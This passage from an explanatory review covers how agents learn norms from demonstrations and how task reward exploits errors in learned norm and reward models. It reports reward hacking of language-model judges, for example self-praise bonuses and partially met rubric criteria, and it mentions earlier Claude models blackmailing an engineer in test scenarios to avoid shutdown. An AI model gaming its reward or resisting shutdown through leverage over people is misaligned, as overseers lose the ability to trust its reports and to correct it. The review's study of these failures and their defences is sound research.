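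### Choosing where to watch the demonstrators

If one environment leaves the reward ambiguous, the designer can collect demonstrations in several. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environments. Their algorithm first requests demonstrations from each available environment in turn, then picks the one it estimates would add the most information about the reward. This is useful when environments are easier to change than demonstrations are to collect. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

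They prove that, after the initial phase, the loss from using the learned reward in any available environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on how many environments there are to choose from. If an environment outside the collection depends on parts of the reward that none of the available ones can reveal, some error remains however many demonstrations the learner collects.

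The experiments used small random environments with 20 states and five actions, and software experts that behaved exactly as the theory assumes. The researchers trained each method on 100 demonstrations from up to ten environments, then tested it on 1,000 new ones. The table shows the largest loss of value, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly varied" collections, every pair of training environments differed about equally. In the "unevenly varied" collections, some training environments were near-duplicates.

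| What the agent learned from | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, environments chosen after an initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied behaviour, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In new environments, a reward learned from one environment did worse than behaviour copied from one environment. The learner had to see several environments before its reward carried over where copied behaviour did not, which is the usual argument for learning a reward. Taking the environments in turn brought most of the benefit in evenly varied collections, but choosing among them made a real difference when some were redundant.

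The saving was larger in a set of 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. A learner that chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The first learner often picked mazes whose goals were walled off, where the expert's random wandering showed that all the ordinary squares were equally good. A similar approach could help an agent learn norms, for example by letting it watch people in a corridor with the usual shortcut blocked. But somebody has to be able to rearrange the corridor, and the people in it will be less consistent than these experts.

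### Principles and examples in language models

The evidence on whether language models' norms carry over to new situations is mixed. Earlier Claude models sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on similar scenarios improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well.

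The newsletter summary *How Anthropic aligns its models* attributes the original problem to training data that consisted of ordinary chats and did not cover models acting with tools. It describes the main advance as teaching Claude to explain its reasoning as well as demonstrate correct behaviour. This fits the small simulations, where agents trained on examples from a narrow range of situations learned something that worked only in those situations.

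### Moving to another community

Most of the tests above keep the norm fixed and change something else. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing communities in *Culturally-attuned AI*. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a cooking game. Each player earned points for delivering onion soup and could give onions to a neighbour with a longer walk to the store, but this left less time to make their own soup. In the first round, Latino players gave away 0.24 onions per soup on average and White players 0.14.

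The researchers learned a separate reward from each group's play. The reward learned from the Latino players gave more weight to sharing relative to cooking, which matched their behaviour. An earlier report on the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), applied the learned rewards to six new kitchen layouts without further training and found that they worked as expected. This is evidence that a norm learned from people can carry over to new environments, although the game is simple and the norm concerns a single choice.

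The study was not designed to train an agent on one group's reward and judge it by the other group's standards, and such tests of a norm model across communities appear to be rare. They would need a way to score behaviour that is right by one group's norm but wrong by the other's. A person's group is also only a rough guide to what that person expects. In the 2023 analysis, a model that included gender, age, race and political orientation explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

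Oliveira and colleagues propose that agents keep learning from the people around them, so that the agents' norms follow local ones. The agents could then affect what they learn by influencing how those people behave. In the second round of the game, a computer-controlled player gave onions to half of the participants, and those participants shared significantly more in the next round. The others shared about as much as before.

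## Does pressure from the task reward find the errors in a norm model?

Training can lead an agent into situations that its norm model has never covered, even in the same park, because the agent keeps trying new behaviour and repeats whatever earns reward. If the norm model misses a violation that also saves time, the agent gets the full task reward with no penalty, so training makes the violation more frequent.

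Suppose a designer checks a norm model on 1,000 routes through a park, and it scores 990 of them correctly. The other ten cross grass, which the model fails to penalise. The model is right on 99% of these routes, but the robot is trained to choose whichever route has the highest reward. If crossing grass is faster than any permitted route, those ten routes have the highest reward, and a well-trained robot takes one of them on every trip.

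### A patch of grass with no penalty

In the running example, crossing the lawn has a task return of 10 and a norm return of −4, and the detour has 7 and 0. Now add a third route across a patch of lawn that no demonstrator went near. Its task return is 9 and its true norm return is −4, but the norm model predicts 0. With a trade-off weight of w on the norm, the robot computes these scores:

- lawn: 10(1 − w) − 4w = 10 − 14w
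- unseen patch: 9(1 − w)
- detour: 7(1 − w)

The patch scores higher than the detour at every weight w below 1, so the robot never takes the detour. It crosses the familiar lawn when w is below 0.2 and the patch when w is above 0.2. With a correct norm model, the robot would not cross the patch at any weight below 1, because the lawn would have the same norm return and a higher task return.

Raising the weight can even hide the problem. At w = 0.1 the robot crosses the lawn and its recorded norm return is −4, which the designer can see. At w = 0.5 it crosses the patch and the recorded norm return is 0, so the designer would conclude that the higher weight had worked.

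When a norm model is correct but has too little weight, the norm return does show the violation. With only the lawn and the detour available, a robot with w = 0.4 crosses the lawn and gets a norm return of −4, and raising w to 0.5 makes it take the detour. The car that Varys and colleagues trained on learned norms alone had this milder problem, since its norm model registered the violation at the junction. A low norm return therefore suggests that the weight is too small, while a perfect norm return is consistent with both good behaviour and an undetected error.

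The other ways of combining norm and task don't help either. If the norm is a constraint with a limit of zero, the route through the patch is permitted because its predicted cost is zero, and the multiplier never rises. If the norm has strict priority, the patch and the detour tie on the norm, and the task reward breaks the tie in favour of the patch. Only a robot with no task reward would be indifferent between the two routes.

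### Agents with a task reward and a learned constraint

A direct test needs an agent that trains on both a task reward and a learned norm model, and a true rule, hidden from the agent, that researchers can use to count violations. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a test on five simulated robots and a motorway simulation built from recorded traffic. The demonstrators were software agents trained with the true rule, and the researchers kept only demonstrations without violations. The learners knew the task reward, inferred a rule from the demonstrations and trained under that inferred rule. The table gives the share of 100 test runs in which they broke the true rule.

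| Task | Adapted GAIL | Simple classifier | Anwar and colleagues | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Biased Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Motorway, speed limit | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

In the Biased Pendulum task, a cart balances a pole and earns more on the left, but the rule forbids going too far left. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which reuses the task, describes a reward of 0.1 per step on the right-hand side, climbing to 1 at position −0.01. The forbidden zone starts at −0.015, so the cart can earn the full reward without breaking the rule only in a strip 0.005 units wide. The task reward pulls the cart up to the boundary,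 where a small error in the learned limit is enough to cause a violation.

This fits the idea that task reward exposes errors in the norm model, but doesn't prove it, because a violation can also happen when the policy fails to satisfy the constraint it was given. Also, all five robot tasks rewarded breaking the rule in some way, yet the violation rates on Ant were close to zero. A cleaner experiment would freeze one norm model, increase the task reward in steps and count true violations at each step. Such experiments appear to be rare.

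In the text adventures of Hendrycks and colleagues, most of the harm that remained under their near-veto came from mistakes in the norm model. Their comparison with the true labels doesn't show whether the task reward pushed the agent toward those mistakes or the agent encountered them by chance.

Constraint inference has some protection during training. If the robot starts crossing the unseen patch, those crossings become training data and lower the patch's score. The protection ends when the designer freezes the constraint and gives it to a new agent. The method can also forbid too much, because it treats every departure from the demonstrations as suspect. This happened with some of the constraints that Anwar and colleagues transferred to new robots.

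### Learned rewards with nothing beside them

Far more measurements exist for language models trained on a single learned reward. This evidence is less direct because such a model gains from anything the learned reward overrates, while the parcel robot gains only from overrated routes that are also fast.

The standard experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so the researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and measured the true reward with the large one.

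The true reward first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues plotted the true gain against d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and larger reward models gave a higher peak. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. It falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning the ratio is e², or about 7.4. If the formulas hold that far out, reinforcement learning can therefore go proportionally further past its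 peak in KL divergence before the policy is no better than the starting one.

Random error alone would not produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true reward keeps rising with the measured one. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, the expected true reward rises by half of any measured gain. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as errors concentrated in unusual behaviour or correlated with harm. The unseen patch is such an error, since the model is wrong exactly where a violation saves time.

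Later studies replaced the reward model with a language-model judge. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a judge of mathematical answers did well on a fixed test set but became unreliable when a policy trained against it. After about 450 training iterations, the judge's rewards drifted away from the scores given by GPT-4o, a stronger model, and GPT-4o's scores eventually fell steeply.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how much of the apparent progress in training was false. A judge model marked medical and science answers against lists of specific criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers asked three frontier models whether the answers really met the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75%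 in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share was lower and did not keep growing, but it was still between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

The design closest to a task reward plus a flawed norm reward is that of Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a known flaw to a judge's score:

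reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer had some irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself, and 0 otherwise. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the clean score fell or stalled. On a medical benchmark, a model trained with the self-praise bonus fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while a model trained the same way without a bonus reached 47.4.

The exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It tended to begin earlier when the irrelevant feature already occurred more often in good answers than in bad ones, although six cases is a small sample for a correlation. This is a problem for norms, because violations often go together with task success. A robot that cuts across grass arrives early, so training reinforces the shortcut along with everything else the robot did on that trip.

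### Which error the agent finds first

A norm model may have many errors, and an agent can exploit only those it tries. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict which errors are exploited first. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a judge as the only source of reward. For each known flaw in the judge, they multiplied how often the model produced the bad answer before training by how often the judge accepted it. This product, which they call exposure, is the rate at which the flaw earns undeserved reward at the start of training.

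In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the agent first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure, while the flaw that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six. Suppose the park robot tries one stretch of grass on 2% of trips, and the norm model misses half of those crossings. The robot tries another stretch on 0.1% of trips, and the model misses all of those crossings. The first stretch produces ten times as many unpunished crossings, although the model is worse on the second.

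The researchers had planted the flaws by fine-tuning the model on bad answers. Without this fine-tuning, the bad answers were so rare that the model exploited none of them in 300 training steps. An error that the agent almost never encounters may therefore stay harmless for a long time. A larger agent, or one that explores more, would encounter more of these errors.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem, and on a hard one, an attempt that fools the judge is often the only one to earn any reward. Each accepted trick on a hard problem had about 2.6 times as much influence on training as one on an easy problem. If the same holds for norms, a norm model's errors matter most where it is hard to do the task while following the norms.

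### Staying close to demonstrated behaviour

If norm models err mostly in situations nobody has demonstrated, the designer can penalise the agent for entering those situations. The usual penalty is the KL divergence from a reference policy, such as one that imitates the demonstrators. Suppose the reference policy crosses the unseen patch once in 1,000 trips. A robot that crosses it every time has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the reference policy crossed it once in 100 trips, the divergence would be about 4.6. Because the penalty grows slowly as behaviour becomes more unusual, a moderate task reward can outweigh it.

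*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence instead, which is 99 for the one-in-100 crossing and 999 for the one-in-1,000 crossing. It also compares the states that the two policies visit, whereas the standard penalty compares their choices of action. A robot that turns towards the patch of grass at a fork makes one unusual choice and then drives normally, so a penalty on actions is small, but a penalty on states applies to every metre it drives on the grass. In all the environments tested, the penalty on states gave a higher true reward than the penalty on actions. In some environments, it was hard to tune the penalty on actions to prevent exploitation while still allowing improvement.

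The penalty should be stronger when the designer trusts the learned reward less. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the method keeps the agent closer to the reference policy when the learned reward is weakly correlated with the true one. But the designer can't observe the true reward, so they have to estimate that correlation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the permitted divergence to the amount of data. In their model, the best achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

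√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the learned reward and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about ln M, further divergence brings no more true reward and risks losing some. They checked the dependence on M with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the formula fitted well. It also implies that data help slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the square root of ln M by only about 41%. The experiments selected or reweighted ready-made answers, so they don't show what happens under reinforcement learning.

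A penalty for moving away from the reference policy keeps the robot off the unseen patch, but also off a new paved path that no courier has used yet. The penalty protects the norm only if the reference policy follows it. Dubey and colleagues penalised their agent for moving away from a policy trained on the task alone. For a parcel robot, that is the policy that crosses the lawn.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty in their reinforcement learning runs did not increase the true reward at a given divergence and only made the policy stop changing earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

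### Ensembles and estimates of uncertainty

Another defence is to train several norm models and use the lowest score. If five models rate the unseen patch at 0, −1, 0, −4 and −3, the robot trains on −4, and the patch loses its advantage. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. Five models that each miss 10% of violations independently would all miss the same one only once in 100,000 cases. If all five learned from recordings that never show the patch, they may all rate it at 0, and the ensemble is no better than one model. The results of Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that shared blind spots are common among language-model judges. The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the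 same. Both often accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, for example. (OpenAI made both judges, so judges from different companies might overlap less.)

Taking the lowest score also increases false alarms. If five models each wrongly penalise 5% of harmless routes, and their errors are independent, the ensemble wrongly penalises about 23%.

The Bayesian norm model in Liu and colleagues' table estimates its own uncertainty by learning a probability distribution over how permissible each move is, whereas Anwar and colleagues' method learns one number. During training, the agent has to satisfy constraints drawn from that distribution, which makes it more cautious where the demonstrations don't make clear what is permissible. Agents trained this way broke the rule less often than those trained with Anwar and colleagues' method on every task except Ant, where the Bayesian rate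 was 2% and the other was 0%. They still broke the rule in 59% of Swimmer runs.

Subramanian and colleagues let the designer choose how cautious to be. Their method describes the permissibility of a trajectory as the fraction of people who would judge it safe, and it keeps a beta distribution over that fraction. The distribution's two parameters work like counts of evidence for and against. The designer sets a confidence level λ, and the method uses the score φ* that the true fraction exceeds with probability λ:

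P(φ ≥ φ*) = λ

Suppose λ is 90%. A route that resembles 30 demonstrations, with no evidence against it, scores about 0.93. A route that resembles three scores 0.56, and one that resembles none scores 0.1. So the unseen patch would be nearly forbidden, as would the new paved path until somebody demonstrated it.

With the confidence level λ at 70%, violations during training fell below 30% in all five robot tasks except Biased Pendulum. In tests on the Walker robot with λ between 30% and 90%, a higher λ led to fewer violations but less task reward. With λ fixed at 80%, more demonstrations led to more reward, so the designer can tell whether low reward is due to too few demonstrations.

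Even at 70% confidence, the violation rate could exceed 30%, because a learned limit that is slightly too loose could lead to a violation in every run. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee zero violations. The method is also slow because it compares each of the agent's trajectories with every demonstration.

Uncertainty estimates fail when the model is confidently wrong. If the robot's camera can't tell frosted grass from gravel, the patch resembles hundreds of demonstrations on gravel paths and gets a high score at any confidence level. Faulty demonstrations have a similar effect, because Subramanian and colleagues assume that demonstrators never break the rule. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, violations increased with the share of demonstrations that contained them, although Hugessen and colleagues later found little effect in a similar test.

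### Stopping early

The true reward usually rises before it falls, but the designer can't use the learned reward to find the peak and stop training there. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the judge's score was highest at or near the end of training, long after the answers had stopped improving. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's performance peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A fixed stopping point wouldn't work across settings either, because the start of exploitation varied widely in Wang and colleagues' runs.

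Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers while shown the list of criteria, and the researchers compare how probable those answers are with and without the list. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' scores.

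The signal requires a written list and a model that can read it, so it wouldn't work for a robot whose norms come from recordings. It also can't reveal a norm that is missing from the list. Even with the strong judge, frontier models that used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but frontier models that judged overall quality without the criteria preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, which the lists rewarded, but less accurate and less concise.

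Stopping training early also prevents the agent from learning more about the task. It helps least when the agent finds the error in the norm model before it has learned to do the task, because there is then no point in training at which the agent both performs the task well and complies with the norms.

### New labels on the agent's own behaviour

The remaining defence is to show people what the agent now does and retrain the norm model on their answers. The new labels then cover the situations the agent encounters. If the robot crosses the unseen patch on every trip, a reviewer who watches a single trip can catch the error. If it crosses on only one trip in 1,000, reviewers who watch 100 trips have about a 90% chance of missing it. Relabelling therefore works best on errors the agent already makes often, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so in a real park.

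The norm model itself has to learn from the new labels. In MORAL, people's answers change only the weights. Even if a person always prefers the detour to the patch, both routes still have a norm score of 0, so the answers can only lower the weight on deliveries. MORAL's agents resisted deliberately bad answers in one test, but both norm rewards in that test were sound. LEMUR, which keeps retraining its rewards on new comparisons, could learn to penalise the patch.

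Fixing one error may only lead the agent to exploit another. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a model against a small language-model judge, and the model wrote overlong and repetitive replies. Adding filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these exploits but led to others. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the first exploited flaw blocked by a rule. Exploitation shifted to a different flaw and began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

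Designers can avoid some rounds of this by estimating the exposure of each flaw before training. Lyu and colleagues needed about 4,000 sampled answers for the estimate, or 5% of what one training run produces. The estimate predicts only which flaw will be exploited first. In several runs, a flaw that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one. The estimate also covers only flaws that somebody has already thought of.

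It is still unclear how much fresh labels improve on labels collected in advance. Aouad and colleagues' formula assumes the comparisons are chosen beforehand, and they leave labels collected in response to the agent's behaviour to future work. Both kinds of label also depend on the reviewer's judgement. If frosted grass looks like gravel in the video, the reviewer will approve the crossing, and retraining will reinforce the norm model's error.
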